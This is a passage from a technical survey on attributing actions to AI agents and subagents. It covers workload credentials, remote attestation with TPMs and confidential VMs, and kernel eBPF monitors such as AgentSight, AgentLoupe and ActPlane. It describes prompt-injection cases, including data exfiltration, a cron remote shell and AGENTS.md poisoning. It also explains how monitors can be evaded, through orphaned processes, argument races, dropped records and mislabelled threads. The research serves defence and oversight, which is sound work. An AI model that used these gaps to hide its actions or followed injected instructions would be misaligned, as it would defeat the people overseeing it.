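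Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory IETF draft by an Anthropic employee, approaches the problem from the side of companies that host many agents for each customer. The people who create agents often aren't allowed to set up credentials at the services those agents use. According to Carleton, separate credentials therefore don't get issued in practice, and all of a customer's agents share one. The service then can't attribute an action to an individual agent. His proposal works as follows:

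1. The customer's administrator tells the service once to trust the hosting platform's signing keys for that customer.
2. The platform gives each new agent a permanent identifier that it will never reuse, without contacting the service.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a short-lived token with the agent's identifier and properties, such as its group or role.
4. The service's authorization server accepts the token, even if it has never seen that identifier, and issues an access token.
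5. The service decides what the agent may do from its properties and logs the identifier.

Carleton forbids services from deriving permissions from parts of the identifier, so they couldn't use the shared-name approach. They would use properties instead, which lets the administrator write a policy for a role before any agent has it. If the platform gave each subagent an identifier, removing the registration step would also suit short-lived subagents better than SPIRE's entries do.

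However, the service would have to trust the platform more. SPIRE bases a name on facts from the kernel and Kubernetes, while Carleton's platform can name any agent it hosts from its own records. If the platform confuses two agents, the service can't detect the error. The platform's signed token is also a bearer token, and the draft leaves protection against theft for future work. Carleton says the draft doesn't describe a product or represent Anthropic's position.

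Another individual draft, Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, also seeks independent identities for agents.

### The script's credential

Suppose the container in the running example is a Kubernetes pod, and SPIRE has one entry for its namespace and service account. The runtime, subagent B and B's script can all get a credential with the name "coding-agent" if they can reach the SPIRE agent's socket. The repository no longer needs the developer's token, and its log can show which requests came from the agent and which came from her. But the credential doesn't show that the agent was working for her, or which process in the pod made the request.

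The administrator can separate B from the runtime by giving them different user accounts and replacing the broad entry with one for each account. The script inherits B's account, so it can get a credential in B's name. If the gateway ends the encrypted connection, either the gateway has to check B's certificate and pass the name to the repository, or the script has to sign its request so that the repository can check it. The separation fails if B can read the runtime's key or use one of the runtime's connections.

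Subagent A matches the same entries as the main agent. A launcher outside the container could request a separate credential for A as a delegate. But the repository would then receive a valid signature on A's name even if the runtime had chosen the wrong conversation.

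## What does remote attestation add when the host is not trusted?

SPIRE has to trust the machine that supplies the facts about a workload. An intruder in that machine's kernel or a dishonest cloud operator could falsify those facts without the code repository detecting it. Remote attestation gives the repository a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about the software the machine has loaded.

### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

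The Internet Engineering Task Force has a common vocabulary for this, called the RATS architecture (for Remote ATtestation procedureS). Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the main terms, which apply to the running example as follows:

| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The agent's machine |
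| Evidence | A set of claims about the attester, usually signed | Hashes of the software it has loaded |
| Reference values | The values that acceptable evidence should match | Hashes of approved releases |
| Verifier | The system that checks the evidence against a policy | A service that the repository's owner trusts |
| Relying party | The system that uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The code repository |

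An agent that hashes its own code and reports the result is only making a claim about itself. The architecture therefore has one part of the attester measure another, and isolates them so that the measured part can't alter the measuring part. The verifier also needs a reason to trust the measuring part, which is usually that the chip's manufacturer has certified the key that signs the evidence.

The verifier's result can reach the repository in two ways. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to any service it uses. SPIRE similarly checks a machine before issuing credentials for it. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the repository, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model needs fewer checks when one agent makes many requests, but the result may be out of date by the time the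 repository sees it.

### Measured boot

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds signing keys and platform configuration registers (PCRs). Other components have to send the TPM measurements, usually hashes, because it doesn't inspect the machine itself.

During a measured boot, the firmware hashes each component before handing control to it, as Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* describes. Software can't write a value of its choice to a register. According to 3mdeb (2020), a company that works on boot firmware, the only way to change a register apart from resetting it is to extend it, which means joining the old value to the new measurement and hashing the result:

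```
new register = hash(old register, measurement)
```

For a machine that starts a bootloader and then a kernel, with one register that begins at zero, the calculation is:

```
M1 = hash(bootloader)     R1 = hash(0, M1)
M2 = hash(kernel)         R2 = hash(R1, M2)
```

A verifier that has the approved values of M1 and M2 can calculate R2 and compare it with the value from the TPM. Suppose an attacker has altered the bootloader. The firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the register already holds a different value, R1′, when the attacker's code starts. That code can send the approved M2 instead of the kernel's real measurement, but the result is hash(R1′, M2), which doesn't match R2. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a measurement that turns R1′ into R2, which isn't feasible with a modern hash function. TPM 2.0 chips use SHA-256 in practice, according to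 coreboot's *Measured Boot*.

Settings matter as well as programs, because a genuine kernel can start with its protections turned off. On current Linux systems, systemd lists the bootloader's configuration file and the kernel's command line among the items measured at boot.

A register value can't show which components produced it, so the firmware also keeps a log. Before trusting the log, the verifier requests a quote from the TPM, which is a signed copy of the register values. It then applies the extend rule to each log entry and checks that the results match the quoted values.

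A TPM can also keep a secret sealed until certain registers have approved values, as UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* explains. An administrator could seal an agent's signing key this way, making it unavailable if the machine started with an altered kernel. Sealing doesn't help if an intruder takes over the kernel after the machine has unsealed the key.

### Measuring files after boot

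Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the measurements once the kernel is running. When a process runs or opens a file that the administrator's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds a record to a log and extends a TPM register, normally PCR 10. *IMA Event Log*, part of the IMA documentation, estimates that a boot log may hold 50 events, while an IMA log can hold 10,000 to 100,000.

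The kernel adds each record to the log just before it extends the register, so the log may contain a few records that the quote doesn't cover yet. The verifier replays the log until the result matches the quote and ignores the remaining records. At the next check, it can continue from the last verified value instead of replaying the whole log.

IMA is much less useful for finding the caller. Its records can include a file's hash, path, signature, owner and permissions, but the format has no field for the process or session that used the file. The user ID in some records belongs to the file's owner, not to the user who ran the file. The kernel also adds few new records once it has measured most of the files on a machine. If subagent B runs a compiler that the main agent has already used, the log may not change.

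If the policy covers B's script, IMA can record the script's hash, but the verifier has no reference value for a file that the agent has just written. The record could still help an investigator with a copy of the script check whether the machine loaded it. If one process reads a file while another has it open for writing, IMA can't produce a reliable hash and logs a violation instead. This could happen often on a machine where several agents edit the same project.

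### Confidential virtual machines

A TPM is less helpful against a dishonest cloud operator. The operator's hypervisor can read and change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, and the machine's TPM is usually a program that the operator runs. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so the hypervisor cannot read it, and prevents the hypervisor from changing it unnoticed.

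AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial memory contents at launch, and a separate security processor on the same chip signs a report containing the result. AMD certifies the signing key. In Intel's version, TDX, a protected component called the TDX module measures the initial memory. It also provides four registers that software in the virtual machine can extend later, much like those of a TPM. Another protected program, the quoting enclave, signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel.

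In both systems, the launch measurement covers only what was in memory at the start, which may be little more than the firmware. The firmware therefore has to check or measure the kernel, and the kernel has to do the same for the agent's software. If either step is missing, the report can be valid even though the software loaded from that point on is unknown.

The operator can still delay the virtual machine or switch it off. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) also excludes from the attacks its SEV-SNP system can resist both physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. So a confidential virtual machine protects an agent from an operator who controls the hypervisor, but not necessarily from one who attaches equipment to the memory. Anyone who extracts the key that signs attestation reports can forge evidence for software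 that never ran.

### Connecting a request to the report

A report about a machine isn't yet evidence about a request. The usual way to connect the two is to put a hash of the workload's public key in the report. Suppose the agent's workload runs in a confidential virtual machine and the repository does its own verification:

1. The workload creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the virtual machine's protected memory.
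2. The repository sends a nonce, which is a random value that it hasn't used before.
3. The workload requests a report and supplies the nonce and a hash of its public key.
4. The processor signs a report containing these values and the launch measurement.
5. The repository checks the signature, compares the measurement with its reference values, and confirms that the nonce and the key's hash are correct.
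6. The workload signs its later requests with the private key, or uses the key to set up an encrypted connection.

The nonce stops anyone from using an old report, but it doesn't show where the current connection comes from. Suppose the report contained the nonce but not the key's hash. A program on an unapproved machine could connect to the repository, pass the nonce to an approved machine and return that machine's report as its own. The report would be genuine and fresh, so it would pass every check, but the requests would come from the unapproved machine. With the key's hash in the report, the program would also need the private key. Birkholz and colleagues state the general requirement that evidence must be securely associated with the environment it describes.

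The link is lost again if later requests arrive without a signature over some other connection, such as one that a gateway has opened.

The key's hash identifies the virtual machine but not necessarily the process inside it. Any process that can request a report can supply the hash of its own key. If both subagents can request reports, each can get a valid one with the same measurement and a different key, and the repository can't tell which subagent holds which key. The image's builder should let only one small service request reports, and that service can check the calling process before requesting one for it.

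A nonce also gives only a rough idea of how current the evidence is. According to Birkholz and colleagues, it shows that the machine signed the claims after the verifier chose the nonce, but the machine may have collected them much earlier. A virtual machine that has run for three weeks can produce a fresh signature over its three-week-old launch measurement. Its state can also change immediately after it signs. More frequent checks help only if the evidence includes something that changes, such as an IMA log.

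### Copies of approved software

Anyone who can get the agent's virtual machine image can start another copy on genuine hardware, and the copy will have the same launch measurement. An attacker could therefore run the approved software with their own prompts. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, the repository needs a list of approved keys or some other proof that the virtual machine belongs to its customer.

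The keys also distinguish one copy of an agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can copy them, so nobody can ensure that an agent instance is unique without tying it to hardware. If each virtual machine creates its own key and never exports it, the repository can recognise a copy for as long as it keeps its key.

### Omega

The simplest way to give every agent its own report and key would be to run each one in a separate confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds for such a machine, which would be too slow for a subagent with a ten-second task. They also reported that AMD's system is limited to about 500 of these machines per server. Their system, Omega, instead runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine.

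Omega uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. A small program called the trusted monitor has the highest level and contains a virtual TPM that the cloud operator can't alter. The software that manages the agents, called the orchestrator, runs at the next level. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level used, where they can't change the components above them. Omega measures the software in layers:

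| What Omega measures | What takes the measurement | When |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The trusted monitor | The processor | At launch |
| The firmware, platform software and orchestrator | The monitor's virtual TPM | During boot |
| The agent's code and policy, the model and any add-on weights | Omega's attestation service | When an application first runs |
| The user's input and policy, and the agent's result | Omega's attestation service | On each request |

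The graphics processor that runs the model produces its own report. Omega puts the hash of that report in the virtual machine's report, together with the user's nonce and the hash of a public key. The user and Omega then use the public key to agree on an encryption key for later requests. Because Omega stores its earlier measurements, each new report only adds what has changed. This exchange is for users who send tasks to Omega, so a repository that receives requests from Omega's agents would need its own similar check.

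In Omega, each agent runs in a sandbox called a trustlet, which has its own memory and no direct access to the network or storage. The orchestrator gives the agent an identifier when it starts and handles all its messages to tools and other agents, so it can record which agent sent each one. Two agents with the same code have the same measurement but different identifiers and sandboxes. Software assigns these identifiers, as it does the session labels in Claude Code, but Omega's agents can't alter the orchestrator, and an outside party can check which version of it is running. If one trustlet held two conversations with the model, the sandboxing wouldn't distinguish them.

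In tests averaged over 100 runs, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Attesting the input and output took about 0.2 seconds more. Omega can reuse most of these results, so attesting a new subagent on a platform that is already running wouldn't take the full time. Starting an agent took roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than starting a confidential virtual machine. When Bodea and colleagues compared the time per turn on a set of web tasks, Omega was 5% to 20% faster than separate confidential virtual machines and on average 36% slower than ordinary containers, not counting the time spent on measurement.

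The prototype doesn't yet include the privilege levels, and the team ran its tests without the measured boot. They estimate from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time. They also used the program Tamarin to prove that the design of the attestation protocol has the intended security properties, assuming that the hardware's reports are sound. Neither the proof nor the speed tests show that a trustlet would contain a hostile agent.

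### When approved code follows a hostile prompt

Omega's design assumes that a validated component behaves as its measurement implies. The measurements of the agent's program and the model, like a code signature, stay valid after a prompt injection. The measurement of the user's input may not reveal the attack either, because the attacker's text can arrive later in a web page or a tool's output.

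Omega uses separate policies to stop these actions. The orchestrator checks each tool request against them, and they can limit, for example, which server the agent may contact and how often it may call a function. In tests on five types of attack with GPT OSS 120B, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. One of the five policies asks the user to confirm the action, so that result depends on the user refusing. The attacks also reduced how often the agent chose the correct tool call, from 99% on normal prompts to 71.2%. With the policies active, the rate under attack was 81%.

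These policies limit what a misled agent can do, but the signed measurements still describe its code and data. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose attesting the agent's behaviour as well. Their system, AEGIS, is for shared scientific computers, where an agent usually has all the file permissions of the person who started it. It works in four steps:

1. The user or administrator describes what the agent's job requires, such as the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A language model can also draft this profile from the task description.
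2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster.
3. On each computer, eBPF programs in the kernel watch six system calls that open, read and write files, make connections, send data and start programs. A collector signs a summary of this activity every second.
4. A central verifier compares the summaries with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

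The verifier also compares the actions of different agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert about a possible hidden channel, even if each action looks normal on its own.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one computer with four kinds of attack. In three, hostile instructions arrived through shared project files, a shared temporary folder or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents worked together to send data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the one-second reporting interval because the researchers started each attack midway through an interval. It rose to 5 seconds when reports came every 10 seconds.

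The median amount of data that left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. This is very little for a scientific dataset, but it could be enough for a password or access key.

In a separate controlled test, AEGIS detected all four attacks, while network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two. AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with an optional list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with this result.

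The central verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time at the default interval. Watching the system calls added more overhead. In tests that only repeated one call, opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28.3% longer. In the controlled study of mixed work at the default interval, the overhead was 1.1% for 10 agents and 4.01% for 500.

AEGIS assumes a trustworthy kernel, collector and scheduler, so by itself it doesn't protect against the hostile host that confidential virtual machines address. A measured boot could show that a computer started the approved kernel and collector, but not that nobody had tampered with them since. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles, and that it detects the first violation instead of preventing it. An agent that misuses a permitted action, such as sending a harmful change to a repository it is supposed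 to update, stays within its profile.

The Slurm job number also can't distinguish subagents that run in the same job. The eBPF programs keep separate counts for each process, but AEGIS ties the profile to the job number. To get a separate profile for each subagent, an administrator would have to start each one as its own job.

### The script's request from an untrusted host

Suppose the developer in the running example moves her work to a cloud whose operator the repository doesn't trust. The gateway can no longer run on the operator's host, because the operator could change the gateway's records. The administrator instead puts the agent's container, the launcher and the gateway in one confidential virtual machine, with measurements that cover the machine's kernel, the launcher and the gateway. The gateway creates a key, obtains an attestation report containing the key's hash, and prevents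 the container from accessing the key or the report interface.

When B's script sends its request, the gateway finds B's cgroup in the virtual machine's own kernel, adds B's name to the request and signs it. The repository can check that the signature came from a gateway it approves, running on a kernel it approves. It still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the people who wrote the gateway and kernel. If the script bypasses the gateway, it has no approved key to sign with, so the repository can refuse the request.

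An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine's kernel after launch could use the gateway's key to sign requests under any name, and the launch measurement wouldn't change. Giving B its own confidential virtual machine would protect B's key if someone broke into the main agent's machine, but B would start more slowly. The gateway would still depend on the runtime's labels for subagent A's requests. If B ran the script because of a hostile instruction in the project's files, the repository would receive the same report and an equally valid signature.

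## How can actions be traced to an agent through the processes it starts?

Signatures, credentials and attestation reports describe the program or machine behind a request. But the process that sends a request for an agent is often an ordinary shell or test runner that any user might run. To connect it to the agent, an administrator must find out what started it. The kernel keeps part of this history, and a monitoring program can record the rest as it happens. Some recent monitors also read the agent's exchanges with its model to look for the model output that led to an action.

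### Parents, children and orphans

Starting a program on Linux usually takes two system calls. A process calls fork to make a copy of itself, which becomes its child. The child then calls exec to replace the copied program with the one it is going to run. The exec call changes the program but not the process number or the parent. If a coding agent runs its tests through a shell, the result might be:

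```
agent runtime (4100)
  shell (4182)
    test runner (4183)
```

The kernel records each process's parent, so a gateway can trace the test runner's ancestors up to the runtime. A process's line of ancestors is called its lineage.

A process's link to its parent lasts only until the parent exits. If the shell exits before the test runner, the test runner's new parent is the nearest ancestor registered to adopt orphaned processes, which Linux calls a subreaper. If there is none, the new parent is the first process in the container or on the machine. The gateway can then no longer follow parent links from the test runner to the shell, or to the runtime if the new parent is above the runtime. Many background programs are designed to detach from their parents this way so that they keep running after the terminal closes. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent-Warden* that a misled agent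 could hide a task by starting it through a process that exits immediately.

A monitor can trace processes back to the agent by recording every fork, exec and exit and building its own process tree, which doesn't change when the kernel assigns a process a new parent. Alternatively, it can label the agent's runtime and copy the label to every child, much as children inherit a cgroup. The tree shows each step between the agent and a process, but if the monitor misses a fork, it can't trace that child or its descendants back to the agent. The label still identifies the agent after every process in between has exited, though it doesn't show the steps.

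The monitor must also avoid passing a process's label to an unrelated process that later reuses its number. Cui and colleagues built two versions of their monitor, Agent-Warden. One keeps labels in a table indexed by process number and must delete each entry when its process ends. The other attaches each label to the kernel's record of the process, so the label disappears when the record does.

### Descent and cause

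Lineage shows which process started another, but an investigator usually wants to know which model output led to an action. A process in the agent's own tree can do something that the model's output never mentioned. For example, the model may output a command to install a package, and the package may contain a script that uploads the developer's files. Lineage would trace the upload to the agent, even though the model's output only mentioned the install.

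Lineage also can't show why the model asked for something. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which hostile text leads an agent to change its own memory, instructions or settings. The kernel can trace such a change to the agent's processes, but the agent also updates some of these files legitimately, using the same account and operations. A monitor that sees only the account, the file and the type of operation therefore can't tell a malicious change from a legitimate one. In tests on four kinds of agent work, detectors that caught many kinds of attack also flagged a substantial part of the legitimate activity.

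No outside monitor can follow a particular piece of text through a language model, and *Kairos* (2026) calls this an open problem. A monitor can assume that everything the model has read may have influenced everything it writes, but then much of the output carries labels that may be irrelevant. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that avoids the problem by recording only structural links, such as those between a model call and a tool call, without identifying what in the prompt caused the tool call. Another system, AttriGuard, tries to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text by replaying the agent's work under changed conditions.

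### A job that runs after the agent has exited

Suppose an agent writes a script and adds a line to the crontab, the list of jobs that the cron service runs at set times. The agent's processes then exit. An hour later, cron starts a shell, which runs the script, and the script connects to a server.

The shell's lineage ends at cron. The shell didn't inherit the agent's cgroup, and its code is genuine. Its user account shows whose job it is, but the developer and the agent may share that account. All this evidence is correct, but none of it identifies the agent. The shell is connected to the agent only through the script and the crontab, which the agent wrote and cron later acted on. To find this connection, a monitor must label files as well as processes.

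### A service that acts for several callers

A local service can break the lineage even when it acts immediately. Suppose an agent starts a container by running a small client program, which sends the request to a container service on the same machine over a Unix domain socket. The client descends from the agent, but the new container's processes descend from the service, which was running before the agent started. A database can change its files from an existing process, so a request to it may not start a new process.

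The service can use a pidfd to identify its caller when a request arrives, then record the actions it takes in response. Otherwise, a monitor has to match incoming requests to the service's later actions. If two agents use the database at once, the monitor may detect two requests and two file changes but have no way to match them.

This gap appeared in tests of ActPlane, a system that enforces rules on an agent and its descendant processes from within the kernel. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, 106 of which ended unsafely without enforcement. The system stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these. The 28 failures included uploads and database changes made inside a separate service. ActPlane had suitable rules for these cases but wasn't monitoring the route the agent used.

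### Watching from the kernel

Agent-Warden and ActPlane both use eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel when certain events occur, such as a process starting, a system call, or an ordinary program calling a particular function in one of its libraries. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use memory safely. The program can store data in tables called maps and send records to a monitor outside the kernel. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs, so an agent without special privileges can't replace the monitor.

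### AgentSight

AgentSight uses eBPF to record both what the model tells the agent to do and what the agent's processes then do. According to Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, it works as follows:

1. It attaches to the functions that the runtime uses to encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. It records when the runtime and its descendants start programs, open files or make connections.
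3. It links these events to the model's replies.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

The third step uses three kinds of evidence. The process must descend from the agent, the action should follow a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and text from the reply, such as a filename or command, may appear in the system call.

Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, an agent building a software project followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with incorrect arguments. In the third, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six Claude Code subagents working on the same project, which showed some subagents waiting for others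 to finish or repeatedly retrying because of locked files.

AgentSight increased the time needed to study a repository by 3.4%, to write code by 4.9% and to compile a project by 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from only three runs. Zheng and colleagues write that the three kinds of evidence together establish causes "definitively", but the case studies don't measure how often the links are correct. A time window is also weak evidence of cause, since an unrelated background task can open a file just after a reply arrives.

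### AgentLoupe

AgentLoupe attaches a label when the agent contacts the model, so it doesn't have to match replies to actions afterwards. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe an eBPF monitor that also reads the traffic before encryption and after decryption. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives a new number to the thread that sent the prompt and to the encrypted connection. This number is the label. It then spreads from there:

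| Event | Where the label goes |
| :- | :- |
| A labelled process starts a child | To the child |
| It writes a file | To the file |
| Another process opens or runs that file | To that process |
| A labelled process sends data through a socket | To the socket, then to the receiving process |

The labels stay in kernel maps after the agent exits, and every AgentLoupe record includes one. Bao and colleagues tested this on two attacks with Claude Code. In the first, the agent installed an hourly cron job that gave an attacker a remote shell. AgentLoupe followed the label from the agent to the script, then to the processes that cron started, and then to the network connection. The record had 165 entries covering five model interactions. These apparently formed a single chain with one label, so an analyst would still need the recorded text to find the reply that produced the script.

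In the second attack, one session added an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. A later session read the file and ran the attacker's command in response to an ordinary request. The label on the file connected the two sessions.

Bao and colleagues argue that earlier tools would fail to trace the cron attack for different reasons:

| Tool | What it would record | What it would miss |
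| :- | :- | :- |
| Application logging, such as Langfuse | The prompt and, if the runtime reports it, the tool call that wrote the script | The job, its shell and its connection |
| System monitoring with labels | The job and its link through the files to the agent's process | Which model interaction was responsible |
| AgentSight | The agent's model traffic and its own system events | The job, because cron isn't a descendant and runs it too late |

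These conclusions follow from how the tools work, but Bao and colleagues leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They did compare average running times over five runs. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for studying a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, while AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. With label spreading turned off, AgentLoupe added at most 3.1%, so spreading the labels caused most of its extra time in writing code and compiling.

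### When labels spread too far

File labels make delayed actions traceable, but they can also connect an agent to processes it barely affected. Agent-Warden's rules show how this happens. It puts a yes-or-no mark on each process and file, and after every event it calculates:

```
new marks = old marks OR marks passed on by the event
```

A mark can therefore spread but never disappear through this rule. Cui and colleagues tested it with a script that an agent had started and an unrelated program on the host:

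| Event | Newly marked |
| :- | :- |
| Monitoring begins | The agent |
| The agent starts a script | The script |
| The script writes a file | The file |
| An unrelated program starts a reader, which opens the file | The reader |
| The reader exits | The unrelated program |

The last step marks a parent when its child ends, whether or not the parent used the child's output. Any file that the unrelated program then writes also gets the mark. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing track of short-lived processes and acknowledge that it can produce false links. The monitor found the expected connections in all 30 runs of each version on two types of processor. This shows that it applies its rules consistently, but the test included no unrelated activity, so it could not measure how often the monitor makes false links.

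Labelling too many processes can also make a rule unusable. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a project where a coding agent must not read certain source files but the compiler must. When the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's label, so the kernel blocks it from reading the files and the build fails. An exception for the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can then run the compiler directly and read its output.

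ActPlane keeps every label that reaches a process or file, which preserves all possible sources, but busy processes eventually accumulate many labels. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones and blocks labels from other sessions. These limits keep the records manageable, but a shared service's actions can have several causes at once. If a service receives requests from two agents and AgentLoupe blocks the second agent's label, the service's later actions may carry the first agent's label, with only a link to the second. Bao and colleagues did not test this case, and they say they have not measured how many false links AgentLoupe makes or how many real ones it misses.

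### Lost and misleading records

A busy machine can produce events faster than a monitor can store them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source tools that record how processes and files affect one another. The tests created 50,000 network connections, files or processes. The four tools that build a graph of these relationships lost 90% to 100% of their records in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it produces a list of events and leaves building the graph until later.

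The study didn't include AgentSight or AgentLoupe, so these figures don't apply directly to them. Losing records would probably affect them differently. AgentSight builds its process tree outside the kernel, so a missing record could separate a subagent's processes from the agent. AgentLoupe spreads its labels inside the kernel, so a label can reach the next process even if the record of that step is lost.

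The monitor can reduce the load by ignoring other programs. Houssel and colleagues found that attaching an eBPF program to one container's cgroup added 0.45% to processor time in the process test, compared with 1.66% when the monitor recorded everything and sorted it afterwards. But a monitor that watches only the agent's cgroup will miss the cron job.

Records can be wrong even when none are missing. If a monitor reads a filename as a system call begins, hostile code may be able to change the name before the kernel uses it, so the monitor records the wrong file. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one argument that a program could change in this way. Houssel and colleagues recommend monitoring at the kernel's security hooks instead, because the kernel makes its own copy of the arguments before it reaches those hooks.

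Monitors also miss some links between an agent and its actions. Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through Unix domain sockets, pipes, shared memory or memory-mapped files. It can also lose a file's label when the machine restarts or the kernel frees memory, so a job that runs a week later may no longer be traceable to the agent.

### The price of reading the conversation

To link an action to model output, AgentSight and AgentLoupe have to read traffic that the runtime encrypts. Prompts and replies can contain private source code, personal data and passwords, so the monitor's records need at least as much protection as the agent's own. Both systems also give their records to a second language model for analysis, so the data may go to another company.

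The monitor has to find the right encryption functions in each runtime, and a runtime update may move them. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by looking for words that OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats use, so it may miss prompts in other formats. It also cuts off traffic records at about 128 kilobytes, although it marks them as incomplete. The monitoring may not work at all if the runtime is inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that the host can't read. Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer had to extend the kernel before eBPF programs could trace software in Intel's enclaves (*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*, 2026).

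*ADR* (2026) describes a security monitor that reads conversations from the databases and log files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store locally. Reading these files avoids intercepting encrypted traffic, but the monitor depends on the runtime's records, which hostile code may be able to change.

### Two conversations in one process

In the running example, subagent A and the main agent share a process, so every command they request has the same parent. AgentSight can still match each command to the model reply that requested it if the replies contain different commands, such as a documentation search for A and a test run for the main agent. But if both replies arrive within 80 milliseconds of each other and both contain "git status", the runtime starts two identical commands, and none of AgentSight's three kinds of evidence can show which agent requested which.

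AgentLoupe could separate the two if each conversation had its own thread. A runtime that handles both on one thread could mislead it:

1. The main agent sends a prompt, and AgentLoupe gives the thread label 7.
2. A sends a prompt from the same thread, which now gets label 8.
3. The model's reply to the main agent arrives and asks for a command.
4. The thread starts the command, which inherits label 8 and appears to come from A.

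This follows from the rules that Bao and colleagues describe, including the one that stops label 7 from replacing label 8. They don't report testing subagents that run at the same time in one process.

Wong and Chen (2026) take a more cautious approach in *ExecWeave*, arguing that blaming the wrong agent can be worse than recording the source as unknown. Their system compares the processes it observes with the commands that the runtime reports, and links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits. It correctly made no link when it found several candidates. When evidence was missing, however, it sometimes found only one candidate and made an unjustified link. In the "git status" example, this could happen if it detected one command but missed the other. The cross-platform version checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones. It also increased running times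 by 62.3% to 408.8% in three tests.

| System | What could separate the two conversations | What the tests covered |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AgentSight | Timing and text from the replies | Six subagents, with no count of correct links |
| AgentLoupe | Labels on threads and connections | Two delayed attacks |
| ExecWeave | The runtime's reports, if only one process fits | One real agent run and checks with ambiguous or missing evidence |
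| Agent-Warden | Nothing, since all threads in a process share a mark | One chain of processes and files |
| ActPlane | Nothing, since its rules apply to whole processes and their descendants | Whether agents followed rules |

None of these tests measures how often a system identifies the right subagent when several share a process. A useful test would run many similar commands at once while the runtime keeps a trusted record of which conversation requested each one, then compare the monitor's attributions with that record.

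### Error rates from related tests

In a test of whether it could enforce 38 project rules in 190 recorded pieces of work, ActPlane intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 permitted cases and failed to correct 28 of the 114 violations. All but one of the wrong interventions came from rules that were too broad, so the errors reflect how the rules were written more than how well ActPlane followed processes.

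*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) measured how well investigators could name the agent responsible for an incident from the messages that agents exchange. The score falls when agents are missed or wrongly named, and 100% is perfect. The protocols' own records scored 29.7%, and adding evidence about which agent had used which output raised this to 95.5%. More records of the same kind might not have helped, because those records didn't show how the events were connected.

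Even detailed logs can leave the cause of a failure unclear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who tested automated methods for explaining failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. Both studies concern blame for a bad outcome, which is harder to determine than who sent a request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, found that existing systems do little to combine tracing across several agents with protection against deliberate attempts to make the trace misleading.

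### A script that one subagent wrote and another ran

In the running example, if subagent A writes the script into a shared folder and subagent B runs it, the process record leads only to B. AgentLoupe would also find the label that A's conversation left on the file, if it had separated A from the main agent.

The script can then receive B's label from its parent and A's label from the file. Under AgentLoupe's rules, the script should keep the label of whichever subagent started its chain more recently, and the record should link to the other label. The script's request to the code repository could therefore carry either subagent's label. The gateway should use B's identity to decide whether to allow the request, because B ran the script with its own permissions. An investigator has to follow the link to A to find out where the script came from.

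## How is the chain from user to agent to subagent carried in a request?

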